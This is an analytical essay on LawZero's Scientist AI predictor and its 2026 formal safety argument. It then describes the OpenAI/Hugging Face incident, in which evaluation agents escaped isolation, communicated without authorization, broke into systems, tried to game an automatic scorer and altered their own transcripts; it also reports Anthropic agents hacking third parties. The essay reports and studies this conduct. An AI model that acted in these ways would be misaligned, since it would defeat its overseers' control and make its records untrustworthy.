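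One experiment that LawZero lists among its research tests ordinary language models. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and Kitts (2026) disturbed a model's internal signals while it read one sentence in a text, either by switching some off at random (dropout) or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed, or which kind of disturbance they had used. All eight models, from six families, could easily find the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Most could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise.

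Developers sometimes use dropout during training but not afterward, so a model that notices dropout might be able to tell that it is in training. That matters for the hidden-goal objection, which includes models that behave well only during training. The experiment doesn't show that any model behaves this way, and it is little evidence of whether a Scientist AI would work. None of the listed research includes results from a Scientist AI, and LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

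### Objections to the design

Critics say the plan is too vague where it most needs detail. It requires statements with clear meanings and theories written in some language, and researchers have tried for decades to connect formal languages to the real world. Critics also doubt that a system can learn causes without acting. If two things always occur together, either may cause the other, or something else may cause both, and watching them for longer doesn't show which is true.

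Bengio and colleagues allow the system to write its theories in ordinary language. In the 2026 version, words get their meaning from their use in many contexts. To help the system learn about causes, the training data would include reports of experiments, and people could run new ones that the system suggests. Where the evidence still doesn't separate two theories, the system would average over them. This answers the objection about causes fairly well for a guardrail, which can be cautious when it is unsure. It works less well for a research tool, because a system that has to wait for people to run each experiment will learn more slowly than one that runs its own. The question of meaning remains open, since a predictor could be accurate about "harm" and still use the word differently from the people who set the threshold.

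The design may also be too hard to compute. Researchers have used GFlowNets to find causal theories only in narrow fields, where the theories were short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this but say the method improves steadily with computing power, because the system can generate as much practice data as it needs. That guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited computing power, and they don't say how close a system of a given size would come. Confidence intervals can show uncertainty about the details of a known theory, but they may not account for a theory the system has never found.

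The most familiar objection is that honest answers become dangerous when people act on them. Someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a plan that includes building an agent to do the research, much as Armstrong suggested in 2014. Limiting the system to probabilities doesn't prevent this. A short program could generate a thousand plans for lowering the recorded grocery bill, use the predictor to estimate each plan's chance of success, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. If that plan is to delete receipts, the program acts like the agent in Tallinn's example, even though the predictor's estimates were correct.

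Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do, carry out the answer and feed in the results. They also warn that asking for plans can bring back some of the problems of reward, because a search for plans that satisfy both a request and a safety rule may find loopholes in the rule. They propose using another copy of the Scientist AI to check questions and answers, controlling access, and supporting these measures with laws and treaties. The measures can work only if everyone with a copy of the Scientist AI uses them.

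The 2026 overview proposes two limits for public users. They could ask only about facts, and not about how people or other agents would behave. The second limit would stop someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. The scope of this second limit is unclear, because the same overview gives the effect of a policy on carbon emissions as an example of a useful question, and the answer depends on how people respond to the policy. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the later formal argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

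### How it differs from the proposals of 2012

Bengio and colleagues say that their design resembles earlier AI oracles. The controls in the 2012 oracle paper were mostly outside the machine. Bengio and colleagues keep some of those controls and also describe how to train the machine so that it has no goals to contain. If that training works, it answers Karnofsky's objection that the oracle paper assumed an agent trapped in a box. Their proposal also gives a more precise version of his claim that a tool doesn't want anything, because it specifies which training would count as giving a system a preference.

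Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that even reporting a result involves choosing what to tell people. Reporting only a probability leaves little to choose, but scientists need explanations, and an explanation of a complicated theory has to leave things out. In the 2026 design, the estimator checks whether each statement in the explanation is likely to be true, but a selection of true statements can still mislead.

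The larger change is in how people would use the system. Karnofsky's tool finds plans for a person to approve, which is slow. A guardrail checks an agent's plans automatically and can keep up with the agent, so the restricted system can be useful without replacing agents. But it does replace the person who approves the plans, so the evaluator objection applies to the predictor itself.

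## The formal safety argument for the Scientist AI predictor (2026)

The 2025 plan described an ideal predictor, but a real neural network would only approximate it and might acquire goals during training. In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, in which a team led by Bengio tries to show mathematically that training is unlikely to produce such goals. The team calls the danger "implicit agency", meaning goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in the system's answers. The team argues first that the predictor should be accurate, then that training should rarely make it dangerous.

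### Separating a claim from its truth

Most text records what somebody chose to say, so Bengio's team would rewrite the training data before using it, a process they call epistemic contextualization. Each record would become either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that has actually run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the date and place of publication. They would treat text as a communication act unless it is clearly a factual observation. Adding the source turns text that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", into a statement that is true or false, such as "Bengio said 'Hello!'". The system can take in opinions and moral claims in the same way, without anyone deciding whether such claims can be true.

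The paper's example of a false claim comes from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². Training an ordinary language model on that sentence makes the model slightly more likely to repeat it. Contextualization turns the sentence into a true statement that the Society made this claim in 2025. Fornasiere and colleagues also imagine an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would learn to say so too, whereas a predictor trained on the contextualized records would mainly learn about the people who say it.

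The predictor also has to judge whether the Earth really accelerates upward. The paper treats the answer as a latent variable, a quantity that the system can't observe directly and must infer from evidence. For every record of someone claiming X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. This trains the network to judge facts even in fields where nearly all of its data consists of people's claims.

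Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor initially gives the claim a 50% probability, and that the Society would publish it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, since its members believe it either way. Publication then raises the probability only to 53%. Measurements of gravity, which enter the data as factual observations, range from about 9.78 m/s² at the equator to 9.83 m/s² at the poles. If the ground accelerated upward as one piece, the readings would be the same everywhere. Suppose this pattern has a one in a million chance of appearing if the claim is true and is almost certain to appear if it is false. The probability of the claim then drops to about one in a million.

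More copies of the Society's text would hardly change this, as long as the predictor recognizes them as copies. A campaign that invented thousands of apparently independent sources would be harder to discount. Bengio's team expects contextualization to give partial protection against planted data, but does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training data or corrupt the rewriting process.

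The paper defines what the rewritten data should look like but gives no finished algorithm for producing it. Sorting records into facts and claims would sometimes take judgment. The paper lists "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a factual record, for example, although it says elsewhere that published scientific theories should count as claims. The predictor treats factual records as true, so a record wrongly labeled as fact could mislead it about everything that depends on that record. The evaluator objection therefore applies to the person or software that decides which records are facts.

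### How the system forms an answer

The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. A second model, the Explainer, proposes statements that could help answer the question. If the question is whether the Earth accelerates upward, the Explainer might propose that the Earth is roughly a sphere, that gravity varies with latitude and that the Flat Earth Society's members sincerely believe their text. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how likely the claim would be if the statements were true. The system can repeat this with other sets of statements and average the results. The Explainer affects which explanations the Predictor evaluates, but only the Predictor assigns them probabilities.

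Training moves the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, which the 2025 plan described as an average over all theories. The loss, which measures the Predictor's error, is zero only when every answer matches the posterior. The posterior can still be wrong about the world if the data is incomplete or misleading. "Honesty" in the paper's title means reporting what the evidence supports, even if that turns out to be false.

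The Predictor starts from random settings instead of a pre-trained language model, because such a model would already have learned from uncontextualized text. LawZero's short-term plan for a guardrail, by contrast, started from an existing model. Bengio's team argues that starting from scratch need not make the Predictor less capable than a language model trained with the same data and computing power. Contextualization only adds information to the text, so a good Predictor could still predict the next word by estimating the probability of each possibility. No experiment in the paper tests this. The team suggests fine-tuning existing models on contextualized data to see whether they become safer or reason better, but the safety argument would not cover those models.

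### Training that ignores consequences

The paper's central requirement is consequence invariance, meaning training never selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its predictions. The loss, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep must not depend on what happens, or what anyone expects or wants to happen, when people receive the answers. The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. For example, training may penalize it for forecasting a flood badly, but not for giving an answer that led to a flood.

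Consequence invariance prevents even a forecast of good effects from influencing training. This is stricter than MONA, where an overseer approves an action because it looks likely to turn out well.

Observations made after a predictor's release may be used only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a later training run. An early critic of the 2025 plan worried that a system could leave notes for itself by changing things in the world that later come back as data. Under the new rule, the current run never rewards the system for doing so. But one predictor's answers could still shape the data that trains the next, and the paper's analysis doesn't cover deliberately manipulated data. The rule would also have to cover a company's choice among finished predictors, because keeping only those whose published forecasts had worked out well would again select for consequences.

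The team also states the requirement mathematically. Imagine a relabeling σ that swaps possible futures, for example by exchanging heads and tails in every coin toss yet to happen. It must leave the past alone and must not change how likely any future was at the outset. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such relabeling, where y is the event in question and x is the information given. The Bayesian posterior always has this property, because it depends only on the initial probabilities and the past data, and σ changes neither.

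A simplified version of the paper's example shows what consequence invariance can prevent. A marker starts at 0 and moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. It moves right with whatever probability the system announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is accurate because announcing it makes it true, so accuracy doesn't limit where the system sends the marker. Consequence invariance requires the system to treat left and right as mirror images. If it announces a 70% chance of moving right from −3, it must announce a 30% chance of moving right from +3. It therefore can't steer the marker to +5, because that would require a chance above 50% at both −3 and +3.

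However, the same pair of forecasts steers the marker toward 0, and the rule allows this because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper calls a critical caveat but does not analyze. The paper also says that the mathematical property is hard to test from a system's answers, and that its relation to the practical rule for engineers needs more work.

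### What the guardrail releases

As in LawZero's toxin example, the guardrail compares the risk of harm with and without an answer. The designers choose a harmful event H, and the paper measures its risk in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. The guardrail calculates

increase in risk = log-odds of H if the answer is released − log-odds of H if no answer is released

The guardrail withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. It would presumably release the one-in-a-million estimate for the flat-Earth claim, since telling people that the ground isn't accelerating upward is unlikely to hurt anyone.

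Because the guardrail uses log-odds, it is most sensitive where harm is otherwise rare. An answer that raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 20% to 21% adds about 0.06. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, although each adds one percentage point of harm. Designers who care about the number of people harmed might want an additional limit.

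The safety argument uses a second limit for the entire period of use, because a limit on each answer doesn't cap the total risk. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than this second limit, compared with never answering.

The definition makes that comparison using the ideal posterior's probabilities. If nothing in the evidence points to a hazard, a predictor that fails to warn about it does not count as dangerous. The argument therefore covers only the harm a predictor could do by departing from the evidence.

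### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor. At any step of training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The paper defines the two terms by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate. Before training, when the networks have random settings, some fraction of those in each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within a band.

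Suppose that no more than one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, so R_shell is 10⁻⁹. The bound then depends on C_bad:

| C_bad | Upper limit on the probability of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 |

In the last row the theorem says nothing, since no probability is greater than 1.

The proof is short. Say that training ends in band A 10% of the time and in band B the other 90%. The dangerous fraction before training was one in a billion in A and one in two billion in B. If training multiplies each fraction by at most 1,000, the overall probability is at most

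0.1 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.55 × 10⁻⁶

which is below the limit of one in a million. The general proof is the same sum over all the bands. It is correct but does little of the work, because everything depends on whether the two terms are small, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either of them directly in practice.

The bands are necessary because a trained predictor is far more accurate than a random one, so comparing the two groups as a whole would reveal little. But the bands also make R_shell hard to measure. Networks with random settings are almost never accurate, so sampling millions of them would provide almost no information about the low-loss bands, where a finished predictor would be.

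### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio's team argues that serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. In their example, the Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to users who were healthy when they started. Harming 100 users might take 100 bad replies to each, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

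The paper offers this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes often share a cause. If a predictor wrongly believes that it is healthy for users to withdraw from their friends, it could approve every one of those replies for the same reason. The estimate changes enormously with the number of independent errors that the harm requires:

| Independent errors needed | Fraction of predictors that make them all |
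|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

The paper's appendix replaces the assumption of independence with one about geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a vector with one coordinate for each possible question. Predictors in the same band have vectors of about the same length, and a dangerous predictor's vector has an unusually large share of its squared length in the coordinates that matter for H. If 10,000 of a million coordinates matter and the vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, those 10,000 hold 1% of the squared length on average. If harm requires 2%, the paper's formula puts the fraction of dangerous predictors below about 10⁻⁸⁴⁹.

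Neural networks don't spread their errors evenly in this way, and the appendix allows for that. Its general bound for a band is

dangerous fraction after training ≤ exp(K + K₀ + log N − S)

Here S measures how rare the harmful pattern is among predictors in the band, and N is the number of different patterns that would do harm. K₀ corrects for random settings that happen to favor harmful patterns, and K measures how much training can favor those patterns. If S is 1,000 and the other terms add up to 100, the bound is e⁻⁹⁰⁰. If many harmful errors can occur without changing the loss much, S might be only 50, which would make the bound larger than 1.

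The case for a small K, and therefore a small C_bad, depends on consequence invariance. Training never rewards a predictor for doing harm, so it can favor dangerous predictors only by accident. For example, their internal structures might tend to be easier for training to find. The team suggests testing whether the information that guides training, such as the size and direction of the updates, can identify dangerous predictors among others with the same loss, which would mean that K is large.

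The team also proposes training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but a search that found none would be only weak evidence for it. If 300 independent training runs produced no dangerous predictor, and the search would have caught any, the result would support a rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million with the same confidence would require about three million such runs.

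### What the paper proves and what it assumes

The paper labels its formal results separately from its informal claims, which makes it fairly easy to see what each part of the argument relies on:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, if a finite C_bad exists |
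| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| Training does not strongly favor dangerous predictors | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior with enough training | Assumed |
| Unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training | Proved from the previous assumption |
| The Predictor understands factual statements as people intend them | Assumed, with an informal argument |
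| The ideal posterior would be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

The result on unjustified confidence also follows quickly from its assumption. An answer counts as overconfident here if the Predictor gives a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Every such answer is off by more than 5 percentage points, so if training makes errors of that size rare, overconfident answers will be rare too. The guarantee covers the questions that people typically ask, so the Predictor could still be badly overconfident about an unusual one.

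The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that training leaves dangerous predictors rare. If the Predictor approaches the ideal posterior, and that posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the Predictor becomes safe with enough computing power. This result does not require C_bad or R_shell. But it applies only in the limit, and companies have to release predictors after finite training.

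When LawZero announced the paper, it claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This reasonably describes the training objective, which penalizes harmful mistakes because they are mistakes. It doesn't hold for the whole system, since every answer the guardrail withholds makes the system less useful.

### A planner inside the Predictor

In response to the hidden-goal objection, the paper argues that the theorem applies whatever goes on inside the network. An internal planner can do serious harm only by making the Predictor underestimate risk on many questions, and any predictor that does so already counts as dangerous. If such predictors are rare and training doesn't favor them, there is no need to detect the planner.

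This avoids having to define or find a goal inside a neural network, but it makes the argument depend more on the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. In a network with no planner, 10,000 harmful mistakes might be 10,000 separate coincidences, but if the network contains a planner with a harmful goal, that alone explains them all. R_shell then depends on how many accurate networks contain such a planner, which counting the mistakes doesn't help to estimate. Hubinger and his colleagues' 2019 argument suggests that internal search might be the easiest way for a network to become an accurate predictor. If so, C_bad could be large too, even though training never rewards harm.

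The training objective has to give safety questions a substantial share of the weight, so that a planner loses accuracy by lying about them. A planner that rarely lies would lose very little. If safety questions make up 1% of the weight and the planner lies on one in a million of them, adding a full point of loss each time, its average loss rises by only 0.00000001. It would probably be in the same loss band as an honest predictor.

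Because the Predictor keeps no memory, a planner also can't record a plan while answering one question and continue it in the next. This makes long schemes harder but does not rule them out. Every copy of the Predictor has the same settings and can follow the same policy without communicating. The guardrail's questions may also include a history of earlier exchanges, which would show how far a scheme had progressed.

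### Knowledge the Predictor might not report

A predictor may have information that its answers don't reveal. In the vault example, from a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, the camera can still show a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. They called the problem of getting this information from the predictor "eliciting latent knowledge". Robert Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio presents Scientist AI as a response to this problem, because people could ask what the system believes to be true instead of what some character would say.

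With contextualization, the camera image is a factual observation and "the diamond is in the vault" is a latent variable. The Predictor could learn to interpret that sentence as "the camera will show a diamond", since the two nearly always go together. But according to the paper, the same words occur in many other records, such as insurance claims, police reports and weight measurements. The wrong meaning would fit some of these badly, so a predictor that used it would explain the data less well.

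That seems right for thefts that somebody eventually discovered. It helps less if a capable AI designs a theft that leaves no trace in any record, because both meanings would fit all the data. The paper requires the Predictor to remain uncertain in such cases. For example, suppose a plan has a 99% chance of showing a diamond on camera and a 1% chance of leaving one in the vault. If the Predictor gives equal weight to both meanings of "the diamond is in the vault", it should report about 50%, low enough for a cautious guardrail to stop the plan. But the paper assumes, without proving it, that the Predictor will keep giving weight to both meanings.

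The Explainer offers another check because it must state the reasons for an answer in ordinary language, and the Predictor must give each reason a probability consistent with its other answers. A made-up justification may therefore contradict something else the system has reported. Bengio's team acknowledges that a network could contain knowledge it can't put into words, and calls this problem only partially solved. According to the paper, the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because hidden knowledge becomes dangerous only when it leads to coordinated wrong answers. The assumption that dangerous predictors are rare would also have to cover those answers.

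### Predictions that change the world

When a forecast could affect its own outcome, the 2025 plan was to predict what would happen if nobody read it. The early critic who worried about notes in the data objected that this makes the system less accurate when people use it, because it would describe a world without itself, where its electricity and computer chips were used for something else and the scientists who run it did other work. The critic also doubted that an economic question has a single correct probability when the answer changes the economy.

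The 2026 paper takes a different approach. It treats releasing a prediction as an intervention, an action that sets something in the world to a particular value. Instead of asking how likely a bank run is, the software asks how likely it would be if the system announced a probability of q. This question has a single answer for each value of q, because the announcement is part of the question. The software then looks for a value that satisfies

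q = Q(bank run | the system announces q)

The software therefore publishes 50% for the bank whose only fixed point is 50%. The Predictor has no incentive to push events toward certainty through the announcement, because the software chooses the announcement and training does not depend on what happens next.

This answers the critic's main point, because the forecast now describes a world in which people read it. It also answers the influence objection for the Predictor, as long as training follows the rule. But the Predictor has to predict how people would react to announcements that nobody has ever made. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. The later paper suggests creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is uncertain whether these results would apply to a bank run, which a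 trusted AI's forecast might set off in a way that no past forecast has.

Sometimes any forecast the software announces will be wrong. Suppose drivers stay at home when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, which lowers the actual chance to 10%. If the forecast is lower, they go out, and the actual chance is 90%. The software's most accurate option is to announce 50%, which is wrong by 40 percentage points. The paper allows the software to release an approximate answer like this, though withholding the number and explaining why would be more honest.

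More than one announcement may also be correct. In the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true, so somebody has to choose one, and the choice affects whether depositors lose their money. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to the consequences, for instance by taking the forecast that commits least about the future. The July paper lets the software choose the safest forecast, here 10%, provided it follows explicit rules that people can audit. Choosing this way is an action with a purpose, as Heitzig's criticism of fixed points implies, and the paper does not deny it. Putting the purpose in a rule that people can read, rather than in the Predictor, is an improvement if the rule is good and people check it.

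### Agents and other uses outside the argument

The theorem covers a single predictor behind a guardrail. The paper excludes misuse, agents built around the Predictor, attacks through cleverly worded questions, and interactions between several predictors. The exclusion of agents matters most for the wrapping objection. The paper acknowledges that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not, and LawZero describes agentic extensions as part of its current research.

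Bengio's team argues that a non-agentic Predictor need not be passive, because ordinary software could search databases or run simulations for it and add the results to the question. If a trained component chooses which tools to use, its training must reward it for making predictions more accurate and not for other effects on the world. The team warns that training the Predictor itself on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to avoid. A developer who wants a more capable agent would have an obvious reason to train it this way.

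Little detailed criticism of the theorem has appeared since July. *AI Safety* (2026), published in September, recommends the design as one part of a larger safety system. In its example, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the Predictor forecasts what could go wrong. The paper also calls for independent verification and operational controls around the Predictor. These checks wouldn't show that C_bad or R_shell is small, but if they don't rely on the Predictor's estimates, they could catch some harmful actions that it wrongly rates as safe.

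## Agents in use, their incidents and the cost of doing without them (2025–2026)

Bengio's predictor would have to compete with the agents that the leading companies are building. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026 for the podcast 80,000 Hours, put the companies' combined spending at hundreds of billions of dollars. Wiblin said businesses were demanding capable agents, but he thought many were still wary of using the current ones because they weren't consistently reliable.

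The objection to giving up agents was originally a prediction that someone would build them because restricted systems do less. A developer who gave up agents now would also lose the work that agents already do. Bengio accepted much of this in the interview. He said he had talked too much about predictors without goals, when "the world is demanding and building" agents. He now wants to guard other companies' agents first and later turn the predictor itself into an agent.

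### What a capable guardrail would cost

When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, he said that a guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, TRT World reported. He explained in the 2026 interview that developers currently use either a small network trained to recognize particular harms or a full-sized language model as guardrails. A capable agent might find a loophole in the small network. The full-sized model is harder to fool, but it costs about as much as the agent, and its training gives people the same reasons to distrust it.

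Wiblin estimated that adding an equally capable Scientist AI as a monitor would double the computing power needed, because a developer would have to build two models. Bengio thought this was roughly right, but expected a guardrail to need less computing power than an agent because it specializes in predicting harm. Both claims can be true only if harm is easier to predict than to plan. That is plausible when an agent openly attacks the wrong company, but less so when the harm depends on how several innocent-looking steps combine.

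LawZero can't afford to train a full-scale model from scratch, which Bengio expects would cost billions of dollars. It had raised about $35 million from donors by April. Bengio expected government money to bring the total into the hundreds of millions soon, but he called even that "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' budgets. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts the later Canadian and German funding at US$216 million. That would cover about a tenth of the training even if it cost only $2 billion.

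He therefore plans cheaper demonstrations. One is to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Another is to fine-tune a larger existing model, which costs much less, and check whether it deceives people less as training continues.

LawZero has already run into a problem with the second plan. When its researchers fine-tuned freely available models on almost anything, the models' benchmark scores fell. Bengio suspects that the original developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training would therefore not show that honesty reduces ability. LawZero could test whether it does by fine-tuning a second copy on ordinary text for the same length of time and comparing the two.

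### Whether it can arrive in time

Wiblin reports the critics' view that Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio answered that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable to him, so it would be irrational not to try a promising approach. He didn't promise that it would be ready in time, but he wants a plan that yields something useful however much time there is, beginning with a rough guardrail that probably won't meet the conditions of his theorem. If companies add it to their existing monitors, it may reduce the risk enough to allow time to build a better version.

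Wiblin also explained why many safety researchers work on existing systems instead. If the risk of disaster is 50% and simple fixes could cut it to 10%, those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect new design could remove only 10 more. Bengio replied that people can do both, and that the new approach would cost a fraction of what companies already spend.

His answer is a good argument for funding the research, but a weaker reply to the critics, who doubt that any result will come soon enough to change what companies build. Bengio thinks the obstacle inside companies is a lack of attention more than a lack of money. Their staff concentrate on small improvements to the current method because trying another one and failing could put them behind a competitor. Wiblin suggested that a company already behind might take that risk. Bengio preferred a coalition of governments,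 which could fund a safer design and share control of it.

He also claims that a Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because its training would force it to reason in steps it can check and to learn cause and effect. If so, the objection that doing without agents gives up too much would largely disappear, but nobody has yet trained a Scientist AI to compare with current models. Until someone does, he expects the first customers to be in fields such as banking and defense, where an unreliable agent can do the most damage.

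His longer-term answer is an agent that would take whichever action the predictor rates most likely to achieve the user's goal without causing harm. Searching for the highest-rated action tends to select ones the predictor has misjudged. If the predictor badly underestimates the danger of one action in 1,000, that action may get the best rating. Bengio would use one network both to choose actions and to judge their risks, and would train it not to favor actions whose risk estimates are uncertain. By April he had worked on the mathematics but had said little about it in public. This version would need as much computing power as the leading models.

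A predictor might also lack practical skill, since it never acts. Bengio would train it on records of what other agents did and what happened next. This avoids rewarding it for acting, but someone still has to run the agents that produce the records.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented incident of 2026 began in July, during an OpenAI test of how well several models could attack software. The test used fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to be isolated gained internet access, contacted one another and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

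Wijk and Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13 (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

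Many of the agents had been unable to do their assigned task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An early account in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept solutions to impossible tasks.

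The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found an answer, but OpenAI's version didn't. Most already had what they needed for a passing score, so the attack on Hugging Face gained them nothing.

OpenAI then looked for the causes in training. During a reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the research model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior, which OpenAI thinks may have made the later cheating more likely. Unauthorized communication also increased over such a run. OpenAI believes it began when agents that had learned to cooperate in permitted settings also cooperated where they were supposed to work alone.

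Wijk and colleagues saw agents risk failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the other agents, which a simple drive for each agent's own reward doesn't explain. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes the year's incidents to imitation of people combined with reinforcement learning, and argues that agents have reason to cooperate when their goals overlap. He expects such behavior to become more serious as models improve, unless developers change how they train them. The agents' willingness to take risks for others could also come from human text or from OpenAI's training in teamwork.

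To separate these causes, investigators would need to run the models again and remove parts of the training data to see what changes. The Decoder reported that METR has asked for this kind of access. The July investigation was narrower. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they marked.

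### What the restricted designs might have changed

Nobody has repeated the test with a myopically trained model, a pure predictor or a Scientist AI guardrail, so any claim about what they would have changed is an inference.

A shorter optimization horizon would probably have helped most during the earlier training. OpenAI found one agent that was supposed to recreate a software package but instead obtained the original and submitted a copy, which earned a high reward. Outcome-based training reinforces every step that led to the copy. Under MONA, an overseer would have rated each step and had little reason to approve a search for the original. This works only if the steps are short, because an overseer who judged only the finished package could still have approved the copy.

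MONA could also have made it easier for agents to give up. An agent rewarded only for a correct solution gains nothing by reporting that a task is impossible, but under MONA an overseer can approve of that report immediately. A developer who uses outcome reward could do something similar by including impossible tasks and rewarding agents that identify them.

The attack took place during an evaluation, so the training method could have affected it only through habits the model had already learned. If those habits came from permitted teamwork, an overseer might have approved the same teamwork and produced the same habits. Overseers would also find it hard to judge many intermediate steps in cybersecurity, and MONA could perform much worse there.

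Replacing the agents with a predictor would have prevented the attack, as long as nobody connected it to software that acted on its answers. But OpenAI wanted to know what its agents could do, and a predictor that only answers questions couldn't have shown this directly. It might still have helped by estimating, before OpenAI assigned the tasks, which ones were impossible.

A guardrail is the most direct remedy. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, so recognizing the danger may not have required a new kind of AI. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A guardrail for such a test would have to allow attacks on the assigned target but block all others.

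Large groups of agents are also harder to guard. Suppose a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, its mistakes are independent, and 700 agents each try one harmful action. The chance that at least one agent succeeds is about 99.9%, and that agent can then tell the others how. Bengio warned in the interview that an agent could learn from a guardrail's past refusals, and agents that share messages can collect those refusals much faster.

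The guardrail also needs an accurate record of what agents do. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in altering their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had succeeded in altering small parts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people, but a guardrail that relied on the same transcripts would also have received false information. It would be safer to check each action before it runs, using records that the agents can't change.

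Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. One of its teams had noticed the unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant those signs were.

### Other incidents and OpenAI's delays

Standart's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив* describes unauthorized acts by Anthropic's agents as well as OpenAI's, including hacking third parties, taking over a website and using false identities.

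An agent could also attack a third party because the people running a test are mistaken about the target. Myopic training may not prevent this, because an overseer who shares the mistake will approve the attack. A Scientist AI guardrail might do better, because it would treat the testers' description of the target as a claim that could be false. Suppose it gives a 2% chance that the target is real and a 90% chance that attacking a real target does harm. The probability of harm is then 1.8%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the attack. It would also block many legitimate tests, so someone would have to confirm that each target was simulated before the work could continue. This too is an inference from the design.

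After the July attack, OpenAI began stopping the tests that were still running and delayed its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs. Agents had first gained unauthorized internet access during training, in May.

A shorter horizon would have affected whether training reinforced that access, because useful information from the internet may lead to reward only later. But an agent can try something before it has ever been rewarded for it, so only a control that checked the action beforehand could have stopped the first attempt.

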